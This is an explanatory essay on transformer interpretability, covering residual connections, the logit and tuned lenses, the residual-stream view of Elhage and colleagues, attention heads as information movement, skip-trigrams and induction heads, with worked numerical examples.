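The vector at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Kaiming He and colleagues cared about this sum mainly because its derivative includes a term equal to 1, which lets the training signal reach early layers without passing through the weights in between. They compared ways of carrying the input forward in a 110-layer network that classified small images. The error rate was 6.61% with plain addition and 12.22% with a learned linear map on the skip connection. Because the map could have learned to copy its input exactly, they attributed the higher error to difficulty in training rather than a limit on what the network could represent.

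Vaswani and colleagues put a skip connection around every attention and feed-forward layer, and gave all of them an output width of 512 so that the additions would work. They also normalised the result of each addition:

$$x_{l+1} = \text{LN}(x_l + F_l(x_l))$$

Layer normalisation (LN) subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so each layer rescales everything that earlier layers added, by an amount that changes with the input. *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (2019) contrasts this with newer implementations, which normalise only the copy that goes into the layer:

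$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(\text{LN}(x_l))$$

The newer order is called pre-LN. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explained its practical advantage. The 2017 order needs a warm-up phase with very small training steps. A translation model using that order scored about 34 on BLEU with the warm-up and 8.45 without it. Pre-LN models could be trained without the warm-up and needed only one extra normalisation, just before the prediction.

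In a pre-LN transformer, the final vector is by construction the sum of the layers' outputs, up to the rescaling by the last layer normalization, but this does not hold for the original Transformer.

### The logit lens

In 2020 a LessWrong user called nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, a post about reading GPT-2's intermediate vectors as predictions. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It uses one matrix $W$ to turn tokens into vectors at the start and the transpose of $W$ to turn vectors into word scores, called logits, at the end. The method, which nostalgebraist named the logit lens, has four steps:

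1. Run the model on a text and record the vector at each position after each layer.
2. Choose a layer and apply the normalisation that normally comes before the prediction.
3. Multiply by the transpose of $W$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Apply the softmax and read off the most probable tokens.

This is the same as running the model with the outputs of all later layers set to zero.

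The intermediate guesses for the abstract of the GPT-3 paper were often wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later changed to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the guess was "million", then a comma, but never the correct "billion". In general, the guesses were nonsense in some very early layers, then words of the right type, then something close to the final answer, often well before the last layer.

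Residual connections alone don't guarantee that layers share a vector space. As nostalgebraist noted, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, and the lens would show gibberish. The post gives two reasons why training might avoid this. Skip connections make it easy to leave a vector unchanged. Weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights, favours many small changes over one large one: a change of size 1 adds a penalty of 1 if one layer makes it, but only 0.5 if two layers each make half. Whether a given model has a shared vector space still has to be tested.

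The post's most surprising claim was that GPT-2 discards its input at once. After the first layer, the distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input token. The measure used, KL divergence, gives different values in the two directions, so two readers suggested measuring from the input's side. The change after the first layer then looked much smaller, and some input tokens kept a fairly high rank in later layers. The rare word "plasma", which GPT-2 had to copy later in one test sentence, was very well preserved. The lens shows only what resembles a prediction of the next word, and nostalgebraist warned that the vectors probably hold other information too.

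The post treats each block, attention and MLP together, as one unit and does not divide the work between them. It tracks what GPT "believes" after each layer rather than how the layer arrives at it, and contrasts this with earlier research on what attention looks at. In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a notebook for examining attention and MLPs separately. Geva and colleagues later found that feed-forward layers adjust the leading guess step by step, which explains part of how layers arrive at their outputs, something the lens leaves out.

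### Where the lens fails

The same notebook includes tests on other models, and the lens failed to extract useful information from GPT-Neo, an open family of models similar to GPT-3. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even with the model's last layer kept in the calculation, as nostalgebraist had proposed. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top guess was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

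Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias. They averaged the probabilities it gave to each token over many texts and compared the averages with the model's own. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, a 160-million-parameter Pythia model differed from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model by only 0.0068 bits.

They saw two causes. Later layers may add something that is not zero on average, so replacing their outputs with zero produces a vector unlike any that the final step normally receives. The vector space also drifts with depth, so that the same feature can point in different directions in different layers. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned shift $b_\ell$ for each layer:

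$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens was trained to match the model's final prediction without changing the model. The tuned lens had much lower bias and lower perplexity than the logit lens.

A trained translator could pick up on information that the model never uses. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most influenced the lens and erased them from the model's vectors. In layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, so the lens relies on much the same features as the model.

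In their 2020 key-value work, Geva and colleagues suspected that their model's lower layers used a different space, and the drift is direct evidence that this happens in some models. But a single linear map per layer corrects much of the drift, so the layers' spaces are related.

### Reading from and writing to a stream

In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues named the running sum the residual stream. Researchers had often called the vector at a position an embedding, as if it represented the token there. Elhage and colleagues avoided that term partly because they believed that the vector often holds information about other tokens. They compared the stream to a communication channel. Every layer passes its results to later layers through the stream, which "doesn't do any processing itself". A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes by multiplying its result by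 another matrix and adding the product to the stream. Elhage and colleagues traced the design back to highway networks, and noted that even ResNets apply a non-linear function either to the stream or whenever a layer reads from it.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studied the connections between parts of the network, whereas nostalgebraist had studied the contents of the stream. If the stream is only a sum, these connections can be calculated without examining what it contains.

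Suppose the stream has three numbers, and a neuron in layer 2 writes the vector $(2, 0, 1)$ when its activation is 1. A neuron in layer 20 reads with the weights $(1, 3, -1)$. The connection between them is the dot product, $2 + 0 - 1 = 1$, so the early neuron raises the later one's score by 1. Another neuron in layer 20 reads with $(0, 1, 0)$. Its dot product is 0, and the early neuron has no direct effect on it. For whole layers the same calculation is a matrix product. With vectors written as columns, the later layer's matrix stands on the left:

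$$W_{\text{virtual}} = W_{\text{in}}^{(20)}\,W_{\text{out}}^{(2)}$$

Elhage and colleagues called the result virtual weights. An attention layer has three input matrices (query, key and value), so it has three sets of virtual weights.

Virtual weights follow from the addition, except for the effect of layer normalisation. Nearly all of layer normalisation is a fixed linear step that one can fold into the neighbouring matrices, but the division by the standard deviation varies with the input, so the same virtual weight has a larger effect on some inputs than on others. Elhage and colleagues mostly left layer normalisation out for convenience and discussed the drawbacks in an appendix.

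Many layers can share one stream because, as the zero in the example shows, parts of the network that write and read in separate directions, or subspaces, don't interfere. A head works with a small subspace, often 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands. Even so, space should be scarce, because an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLPs have written to the stream, and together they have 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues called the dimensions "bandwidth" and expected such a crowded vector to be hard to interpret, which was a major reason they worked with virtual weights.

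Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some parts of the network erase what earlier layers wrote. Some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. If such a neuron reads along a unit vector $u$ and writes $-u$, a stream with 5 units of $u$ activates it to 5, and it adds $-5u$, leaving nothing along $u$. Some attention heads attend mostly to their own position and write back a negative copy of what they read there, which would have the same effect. The paper called this "memory management" and said that Nelson Elhage's discovery of such neurons had informed its description of the stream as a channel. It cautioned that although the weights show that a neuron could delete information, the neuron might do so only in certain contexts and for some purpose other than freeing space.

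If the channel does no processing, the layers attached to it must do all of it. The description doesn't show which layers compute and which only pass information on, because it treats attention and MLPs alike. Both read through a matrix and write by addition, and both seem to include parts that erase information. Each position also has its own stream, so the channel alone cannot carry information between positions. The same article separately claims that moving information is what attention heads fundamentally do.

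### Additive but not linear

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure". In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt of Columbia University asks what it is supposed to be linear in. He accepts that a vector late in the stream is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. But researchers often steer a model by adding a vector to the stream, and they can't predict the effect from that sum, because every later layer receives a changed input and responds non-linearly.

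A single neuron is enough to show the problem. Suppose the stream holds one number $x$ and a later neuron adds $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ to it. Starting from $x=0$, adding 1 to the stream raises the final value from 0 to 1, while adding 2 raises it from 0 to $2+1=3$, so doubling the amount added triples the effect.

Hewitt's strongest argument is that expressing a vector as a sum of earlier outputs has little to do with skip connections. In a network without them, each vector is also a weighted sum of all earlier outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest, so by this standard every network is linear. He finds the argument from linear reads equally unconvincing, since a function that begins with a matrix multiplication can do anything afterward.

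A defender can answer that the zeros are crucial. Without skip connections, layer 2's output reaches layer 20 only after 17 other layers have transformed it. With skip connections, it is also a separate term in layer 20's input, and virtual weights describe that direct contribution. Hewitt's argument does not refute this, but it shows that the direct contribution can be a small part of layer 2's total effect on layer 20, since layer 2 also acts through every layer in between.

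Hewitt's argument about linear writes depends on the architecture. His formula normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. In the pre-LN equations that Xiong and colleagues give, normalisation comes only before the MLP, so the MLP adds exactly a sum of its value vectors weighted by the neurons' activations. Hewitt says that even this would be only mildly interesting, because the activations depend non-linearly on the input.

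He grants that predictions are log-linear in the last layer's vector. But this doesn't justify reading a middle layer the same way, as the logit lens does, and he wants such methods judged only by their results. The logit lens's problems with GPT-Neo support his view.

Belrose and colleagues skipped each of the 32 layers of Pythia-6.9B, one at a time. Skipping the first layer did serious damage, but skipping any other barely raised perplexity. They also compared what each layer adds with the direction that would reduce the model's prediction error fastest. In every layer the two agreed in sign at least 95% of the time, as one would expect if layers refine a guess. The agreement was far above chance for vectors with over eight million numbers, but it was weak. The cosine between the two never exceeded 0.05 in size, where 1 would be perfect alignment. Most of what a layer adds therefore doesn't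 improve the prediction directly. Some of it may be information for later layers to use, which would fit the picture of a channel, but this experiment can't distinguish that from noise.

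## December 2021: attention heads described as information movement

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, published the article that named the residual stream. In it they wrote that "the fundamental action of attention heads is moving information". They hoped to reverse-engineer language models much as a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. They began with very small decoder-only transformers, which had no MLPs and at most two layers of attention, typically with 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers.

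The word "moving" describes a rearranged version of the attention formula that is exact for every head in a standard transformer. The article separately gives evidence about what the heads in the small trained models did with the information, and some of that evidence fits the sentence badly.

### Three steps in one formula

With vectors written as columns, a head's three usual steps are to compute the value $v_j = W_Vx_j$, the weighted sum $r_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$ and the output $h(x)_i = W_Or_i$.

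Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so the steps collapse into

$$h(x)_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_OW_V)\,x_j$$

$A_{ij}$ is one number for each pair of positions, so it can only scale a whole vector. $W_OW_V$ is the same matrix for every pair and can change what the vector contains.

Suppose positions 1 and 2 hold the vectors $(1,2)$ and $(3,0)$, $W_OW_V$ swaps a vector's two numbers, and position 2 attends to each position with a weight of 0.5. Swapping first gives $(2,1)$ and $(0,3)$, whose average is $(1,2)$. Averaging first gives $(2,1)$, which the swap turns into $(1,2)$. The order makes no difference because the average works across positions and the swap works within each one.

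Elhage and colleagues wrote this with tensor products. The symbol $A\otimes B$ means that $A$ mixes the positions while $B$ multiplies the vector at each position, and $\text{Id}$ leaves its side alone. To combine several such products, one multiplies the left sides together and the right sides together:

$$h(x)=(\text{Id}\otimes W_O)\,(A\otimes \text{Id})\,(\text{Id}\otimes W_V)\,x=(A\otimes W_OW_V)\,x$$

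This is true by construction, but describing it as movement is a choice, since the formula would also hold for a head that scrambled its input.

The attention pattern can also be written in one line, $A=\text{softmax}(x^TW_Q^TW_Kx)$, without separate queries and keys. A head can therefore be described by two merged matrices, $W_{QK}=W_Q^TW_K$ for the pattern and $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$ for the content. In the small models, each merged matrix has 768 × 768 entries, about 590,000, while the two matrices multiplied to form it have about 98,000 in total. Elhage and colleagues said that running a model with the merged versions would be "horribly inefficient". The merged matrices are also less flexible than their size suggests, because everything still passes through 64 numbers.

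*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* describes the QK and OV circuits as "two largely independent computations" in a summary that McCormick (2025) reproduces in *Patterns and Messages*. The circuits are independent in that neither matrix appears in the other's formula, though both act on the same vectors.

### The same algebra in other words

The 2017 description of attention obscures some of this structure. Vaswani and colleagues concatenated the results of all heads and multiplied the combined vector by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the product equals a sum of separate head outputs. The concatenated form is faster to compute, but the sum makes it clear that the heads in a layer run in parallel without affecting one another.

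Chris McCormick, who writes tutorials on transformers, worked out much of this himself before learning that interpretability researchers already used it. He attributes the usual presentation to the needs of graphics processors. McCormick calls the merged value-and-output step a "message", a term from graph neural networks. He also says a head can be treated as an ordinary neural network whose weights come from the text while the model runs. Each earlier token supplies one neuron, with a pattern vector as its input weights and a message as its output weights. This mirrors the 2017 appendix, which described a feed-forward layer as attention over trained parameters.

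Elhage and colleagues supplied two more descriptions in their appendix. One treats attention as a generalised convolution. An ordinary convolution equals a sum of heads, each of which always attends to one fixed relative position:

$$W * x=\sum_v A^v\otimes W_v$$

Here $A^v$ is the pattern in which every token attends to the position $v$ places away. A trained head can instead attend to a position based on its content, for example the previous verb. The other description treats the residual stream as one more head, with $A=\text{Id}$ and $W_{OV}=\text{Id}$. That would simplify all the equations, but the team decided against it because the stream has different properties from a head.

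Describing attention as movement, as a network built on the fly or as a movable convolution gives the same numbers, so no experiment could distinguish between the three descriptions. The team credited Dong and colleagues with an earlier derivation of the same expansion into paths, and saw their own contribution as using such mathematics to reverse engineer models.

### Freezing the attention pattern

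The softmax makes a head non-linear, but only through the attention pattern $A$. Elhage and colleagues separated out this non-linearity with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every head's attention pattern, and then run the model again using the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. The word scores from the second run are a linear function of the tokens. They called this "a very powerful way to think about transformers".

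The second run is linear by construction if the model has no MLPs and no layer normalisation. Their models did apply layer normalisation, which rescales vectors by an amount that varies with the input. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) argues that this shared rescaling makes otherwise separate parts of a vector interfere with one another. For example, if normalisation only divided a vector by its length, the vector $(3,4,0)$ would have length 5, and a head would read its first number as 0.6. If another head then wrote 12 into the third slot, the length would become 13 and the first number would read as 0.23, although nothing had written to it. Exact linearity requires freezing the scaling factors along with the attention patterns.

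A larger limit is that the frozen model can differ from the real one in exactly the respect that matters. One head computing AND shows how. Position 1 again holds a bit $a$ and position 2 a bit $b$. Let their vectors be $(a,0,1,0)$ and $(0,b,0,1)$, where the last two slots mark the position. Choose the head's matrices so that position 2 has the query $(b,1)$ and

| | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | $(10a,\,-5)$ | 1 |
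| Position 2 | $(0,\,0)$ | 0 |

Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which the weights can absorb, position 2 scores position 1 at $10ab-5$ and itself at 0. The head then writes

$$\frac{e^{10ab-5}}{e^{10ab-5}+1}\times 1$$

| $a$ | $b$ | Score of position 1 | Output at position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 1 | −5 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0 | −5 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.993 |

In the earlier worked example, a head fetched $a$ and a neuron combined it with $b$. Here a single head computes the answer. The value it delivers is always 1, whatever the bits are, so the answer depends only on how much of that value arrives. The head combines the bits in its attention score, where the dot product multiplies $a$ by $b$.

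If we freeze the pattern recorded for $a=b=1$ and change $a$ to 0, the real head's output drops to 0.007, but the frozen head still writes 0.993. The frozen head's output is now a linear function, 0.993 times the position marker, and does not depend on $a$ or $b$. Someone analyzing the frozen head would therefore attribute the answer to a marker that is the same for every input.

These weights are hand-picked, so they show only what a head can do. Position 2 receives the attention when nothing matches and contributes a zero vector. Elhage and colleagues noticed that trained heads sometimes use certain tokens in this way too. To avoid mistaking this attention for information movement, they plotted each attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at the source.

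### From layers to paths

Treating the attention patterns as fixed matrices lets one write an attention-only model as a product and multiply it out. Elhage and colleagues called this the path expansion trick.

The simplest case has no layers. The model maps a token to a vector with a matrix $W_E$ and maps that vector directly to word scores with $W_U$, so the model is the product $W_UW_E$. It uses only the current token, so at best it learns which token tends to follow which, which makes it a bigram model. In larger models the same term remains as a direct path from input to output, and it often represents pairs that don't follow from grammar, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

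Adding one attention layer gives

$$T=(\text{Id}\otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id}+\sum_h A^h\otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\text{Id}\otimes W_E)$$

$$\phantom{T}=\text{Id}\otimes W_UW_E+\sum_h A^h\otimes\big(W_UW_{OV}^hW_E\big)$$

Each term in the second line is one route from input tokens to word scores. A model with one layer of 12 heads has 13 routes, one direct and one through each head. A second such layer multiplies that by 13 to give 169 routes, of which 1 is direct, 24 go through a single head and 144 go through a head in each layer.

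The expansion is exact, again leaving layer normalisation aside. Elhage and colleagues made the stronger claim that one can reason about each route independently. The routes' contributions add up, but each route contains a pattern $A^h$ that depends on the whole text so far and, from the second layer on, also on the output of the first-layer heads.

### Skip-trigrams and the associations in a head

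For a one-layer model, both halves of a head become tables indexed by tokens. The expanded QK circuit, $W_E^TW_{QK}W_E$, gives an attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. The expanded OV circuit, $W_UW_{OV}W_E$, gives how much attending to each earlier token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Together they link an earlier token, the current token and the next one, a triple that Elhage and colleagues called a skip-trigram and wrote with dots for the text between the first two, as in "keep … in mind".

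They found skip-trigrams by searching these tables for large entries. "Israel … K → nes", the one that completes "Knesset", takes two steps:

1. The current token "K" gives the earlier token "Israel" a high score, so the head attends to it.
2. The OV table has a high entry for "nes" in the row or column that belongs to "Israel", so the head raises the score of "nes".

The token "nes" need not occur in the text. The link from "Israel" to "nes" comes from the trained weights, so this head stores and retrieves an association, as Geva and colleagues proposed that feed-forward cells do. One can still describe the head as moving something from "Israel" to "K", but it delivers a prediction of the next token instead of the word "Israel".

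The team compared the one-layer model to storage. They likened understanding it to looking at a large database and knowing what it means to query it, and they later contrasted the two-layer model with the "look-up tables of skip-trigrams" in the one-layer model. These tables are very large, with about 2.5 billion entries in one expanded OV matrix for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The head's two thin matrices and the two token matrices that the heads share produce all of these entries.

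#### Why "keep" also promotes "in bay"

Splitting a skip-trigram between two tables has a cost. Write $a$ for the earlier token, $b$ for the current one and $c$ for the next. Then, roughly, a head can only represent effects of the form

$$f(a,b,c)=f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$$

Suppose one head has learned that after "keep" both "in mind" and "at bay" are likely. For $a=$ "keep", the formula implies

$$f(\text{in},\text{mind})\cdot f(\text{at},\text{bay})=f(\text{in},\text{bay})\cdot f(\text{at},\text{mind})$$

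If both effects on the left are positive, neither effect on the right can be zero, so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues called such cases "bugs" and found them often. They thought the tradeoff was probably good for the model overall, but they had not measured how much accuracy was lost.

A second head could remove the bug by taking over one of the phrases. Alternatively, a head could bring "keep" to the position of "in", where an MLP AND neuron, $\text{ReLU}(\text{keep}+\text{in}-1)$, would fire only for that pair and promote only "mind". The bug therefore gives some support to the view that attention moves information and MLPs transform it, since an attention-only model has trouble with a combination that one neuron can easily compute. The team asked whether such bugs persist in larger models, perhaps masked by other parts, and left the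 question open.

#### Competition between tokens

Skip-trigrams also interact through the softmax. Suppose a resting token scores 0 and "keep" scores 2. Then "keep" gets a weight of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88. If the text also contains a token that scores 5, the weight of "keep" falls to 0.05. The skip-trigram's entries in both tables are unchanged, but its effect is about 19 times smaller.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the attention weight depends on all the earlier tokens, and that only the effect of a given amount of attention depends on the source token alone. In the main text, they nevertheless compared the one-layer model to a giant linear regression and found no "algorithmic mystery" left in it. The comparison is exact when the attention patterns are frozen, but in normal use one token can switch off another's contribution, which a linear regression cannot express.

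### Copying in ten of twelve heads

An attention head that only moves information would pass on what it reads. When a one-layer model predicts the next token, such a head would raise the score of the token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues often found this copying, with heads attending back to tokens that could plausibly come next and raising their scores.

Some heads copied only part of an earlier token. Tokenisers often have a single token for a name preceded by a space, such as " Ralph", but split the same name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space, for instance after an opening quotation mark. At the position of "R", these heads attended back to " Ralph" and predicted "alph". The conversion from the whole token to its fragment is part of the head's OV matrix.

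The team used eigenvalues to count the copying heads. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of a matrix $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ if $Mv=\lambda v$. When $M$ is the expanded OV matrix and $\lambda$ is positive, $v$ describes a weighted group of tokens, such as all plural words, that raises its own scores. Positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common in a random matrix, but more of them should be positive in a copying head's matrix.

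Three matrices for a vocabulary of two tokens, P and Q, show how the measure works and how it can mislead:

| | Effect of P on (P, Q) | Effect of Q on (P, Q) | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token mostly promotes itself | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 4 and 2 |
| Each token promotes the other | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 and −1 |
| Q lowers its own score | (4, 2) | (−3, −1) | 2 and 1 |

The last matrix passes the test, since both eigenvalues are positive, yet Q makes itself less likely. Elhage and colleagues warned of such cases. In their view, positive eigenvalues mean that a matrix copies "on average". They considered such eigenvalues strong evidence of copying but not proof, and said they had not settled on the right definition.

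By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were "significantly copying". Reading the largest table entries by hand gave the same impression. The diagonal of the matrix, which holds each token's effect on itself, also skewed strongly positive. The diagonal check is not fully independent of the eigenvalue measure, because the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal.

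The measured 10 out of 12 is the article's best evidence that heads pass on what they read, but it covers only one small model. That model has one layer and no MLPs, so a head's output goes straight to the word scores without further processing, which may make copying unusually useful. The count also classifies whole heads. A head counted as copying because its eigenvalues are mostly positive can also link different tokens, such as "Israel" and "nes".

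In slightly larger models, the team often saw heads that seemed to copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms. They regarded this as copying "in some very meaningful sense", though the heads do not repeat a token. As the models grew, "copying" took on a looser meaning, so a single statistic for it became harder to interpret.

### Heads that change where other heads look

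With a second layer, later heads can use the output of earlier ones. Elhage and colleagues distinguished three cases, depending on whether the earlier head affects the later head's query (Q-composition), key (K-composition) or value (V-composition).

V-composition behaves like a relay. If head 1 brings something from position 3 to position 5, head 2 can carry it from there to position 9. For frozen patterns, the pair equals one larger head:

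$$(A^{h_2}\otimes W_{OV}^{h_2})(A^{h_1}\otimes W_{OV}^{h_1})=(A^{h_2}A^{h_1})\otimes(W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1})$$

When one head moves information and a second head moves it again, the combined effect is also a movement of information, which the team called a virtual attention head. Q- and K-composition instead affect the attention pattern, and the team wrote that this effect "is not reducible in this way".

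Their main example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose the tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text has just reached a second "D". The first-layer head involved attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity at its own position. For the induction head in the second layer, this information is part of the key:

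| Position | Token | Previous token, written by the first-layer head | Match with the current "D"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | start of text | no |
| 2 | urs | D | yes |
| 3 | ley | urs | no |
| 4 | D (current) | ley | no |

The induction head's query at position 4 amounts to "D", and the only key that matches is the one at position 2. The head attends there and copies "urs", which is the right prediction. If no earlier "D" exists, it attends to a marker at the start of the text and does nothing. In the expanded formula for its attention scores, the crucial term has the form

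$$\text{Id}\otimes A^{h_{-1}}\otimes W$$

The query side stays where it is, the previous-token head shifts the key side by one position, and $W$ is large when the two tokens are the same.

Two of the three operations here move information, since the first-layer head shifts token identities and the induction head copies "urs". The operation in between is a comparison, which tests whether two tokens are equal. Without it, the induction head could not select which token to copy. The comparison happens in the dot product of query and key, as the multiplication does in the AND head.

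Elhage and colleagues thought the two-layer model had become "much more like a computer program" than a look-up table. They tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where statistics about ordinary text are useless. The induction heads still attended to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token. A one-layer copying head needs to have learned which tokens can follow which, so it would have little useful information in this test.

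They also checked the explanation against the weights. If it is right, each induction head should have a matching matrix on the attention side and a copying matrix on the output side, both with mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads were at the positive extreme on both. The team considered whether this was circular, since they had selected the heads for strong K-composition, but argued that the strength of a composition implies nothing about its sign. This answers the objection adequately, although the doubts about eigenvalues in the copying test also apply here.

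#### Measuring the relay

Virtual heads turned out to matter little in this two-layer model. Elhage and colleagues established this by running the model several times with its attention patterns frozen:

1. Run the model normally and save the patterns.
2. Run it with those patterns, save what each head would have written, and write zeros instead. The loss (prediction error) now reflects the direct path alone.
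3. Run it again with the same patterns, and have each head write the output it saved in step 2. The loss now reflects the direct path and single heads, without relays.

Each further run allows longer relays, and the drop in loss from the previous run measures how much relays of that length contribute. Relays through two heads contributed little, but the team guessed they would matter more in larger models.

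The test doesn't cover induction, because with frozen patterns the induction heads attend to the right places in every run, including the run in which the previous-token head writes nothing. The team noted that the result doesn't measure Q- or K-composition. Interaction between heads in the two layers sets the attention patterns, so someone who looked only at this test could wrongly conclude that those heads barely interact.

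#### The corrected diagram

The article originally reported that most heads in the two-layer model took part in no substantial composition. A correction, added to the article after publication, changed this. To measure K-composition, the team multiplied the earlier head's OV matrix by the later head's QK matrix and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the two factors:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}$$

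The size here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For speed, their software reordered the matrices inside the product. This is legitimate for eigenvalues but not for the norm. For example, with

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

the product $PR$ is all zeros, with norm 0, while $RP$ equals $P$, with norm 1.

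The faulty calculation accidentally measured to what extent an induction head builds its query from the subspace that the previous-token head writes to, so it responded strongly to induction and filtered out other composition. In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the model contains more composition than they first reported. Their argument about signs still holds after the correction, because the faulty norm, like the intended one, is the same for a matrix and its negative.

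### Why the models had no MLPs

Attention does all the processing in the small models because they have no other kind of layer. Quanta Magazine (2022) described this design to general readers as a simplification in which the researchers stripped out "all the neuron layers" and all but one or two layers of attention.

Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons for studying attention heads alone. Heads posed problems that earlier work on image-recognition networks had not faced, and studying them alone allowed an elegant treatment. The researchers had also made little progress in understanding MLPs. They could not explain most neurons, except for some about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

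The mathematics extends to MLPs only up to a point. In a transformer with one layer of each kind, a neuron's input before the non-linearity has the same form as the word scores of the attention-only model:

$$a_{\text{pre}}=W_IW_E+\sum_h A^h\otimes\big(W_IW_{OV}^hW_E\big)$$

$W_I$ holds the neurons' input weights. The first term gives how strongly the current token excites each neuron, and the other terms do the same for tokens that a head attends to. One could calculate, for example, that a neuron responds to "in" at its own position and to "keep" at a position that some head attends to. The expansion can't continue past the activation function. The team used GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and wrote that it prevented them from linearising through MLPs as they had through attention.

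Removing the MLPs and freezing the attention patterns left a fully linear model. Freezing the patterns excluded another non-linear part, the step that performs the comparison in an induction head.

Elhage and colleagues expected the findings to carry over in part to large models. They reported that these models also contain circuits made only of attention heads, including many induction heads, which their next paper examined. But they estimated that less than a third of a large model's parameters could be understood without MLPs, since many heads exchange information with MLPs.

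The article describes attention heads as moving information but has no comparable sentence about MLPs. Its running text doesn't mention key-value memories, although Geva and colleagues had proposed in 2020 that MLPs act as such memories. For MLPs, it recommends the approach used in image-recognition research: finding out what each neuron represents, how the network computes it and how later parts use it. The familiar claim that MLPs transform or store information therefore has other origins.

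In February 2023 Chris Olah, who had led the project, added a review of later research to the article. He again named the lack of progress in understanding MLPs as the article's biggest weakness. The team had suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and spreads each feature over several of them. Olah reported that Black and colleagues had found strong evidence that typical neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, and he was relieved that others saw this too. On the question of which features MLPs represent, he could list a video on some rare interpretable neurons, a neuron that other researchers had linked to the word "an", and some seemingly interpretable neurons in a model designed to have less superposition.

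## 2021 to 2024: circuit and factual-recall studies of larger models

The December 2021 article studied small models without MLPs, so it could not show what attention heads do in models that also have MLPs, or where a model stores facts. Over the next few years, researchers investigated these questions in such models, from the 12-layer BERT to one with about 13 billion parameters. They mostly switched off, overwrote or edited one part of a model and measured how its predictions changed.

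### Induction heads in models with MLPs

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked how much of a model's in-context learning comes from induction heads. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They compared 34 models: attention-only models with one to six layers, models of the same depths with MLPs, and much larger models.

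The 2021 article identified induction heads from their weights. This is much harder in models with MLPs, so the new study defined the heads by behaviour. A head counts as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score. The study measures how much a model depends on heads that copy, but it can't measure what share of heads copy, because copying is part of the definition.

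The first evidence was that induction heads formed during the same part of training in which models with more than one layer increased their advantage at predicting late tokens over early ones. Between roughly the third and fifth billion training tokens, this advantage jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" and worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs Dursley" had come earlier.

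To test whether the relationship was causal, the team also changed the architecture. They let each head blend the key of a position with the key of the position before it, which gives a single layer the information that an induction head otherwise needs a second head to provide. One-layer models, which normally never make the jump, now made it, and deeper models made it earlier.

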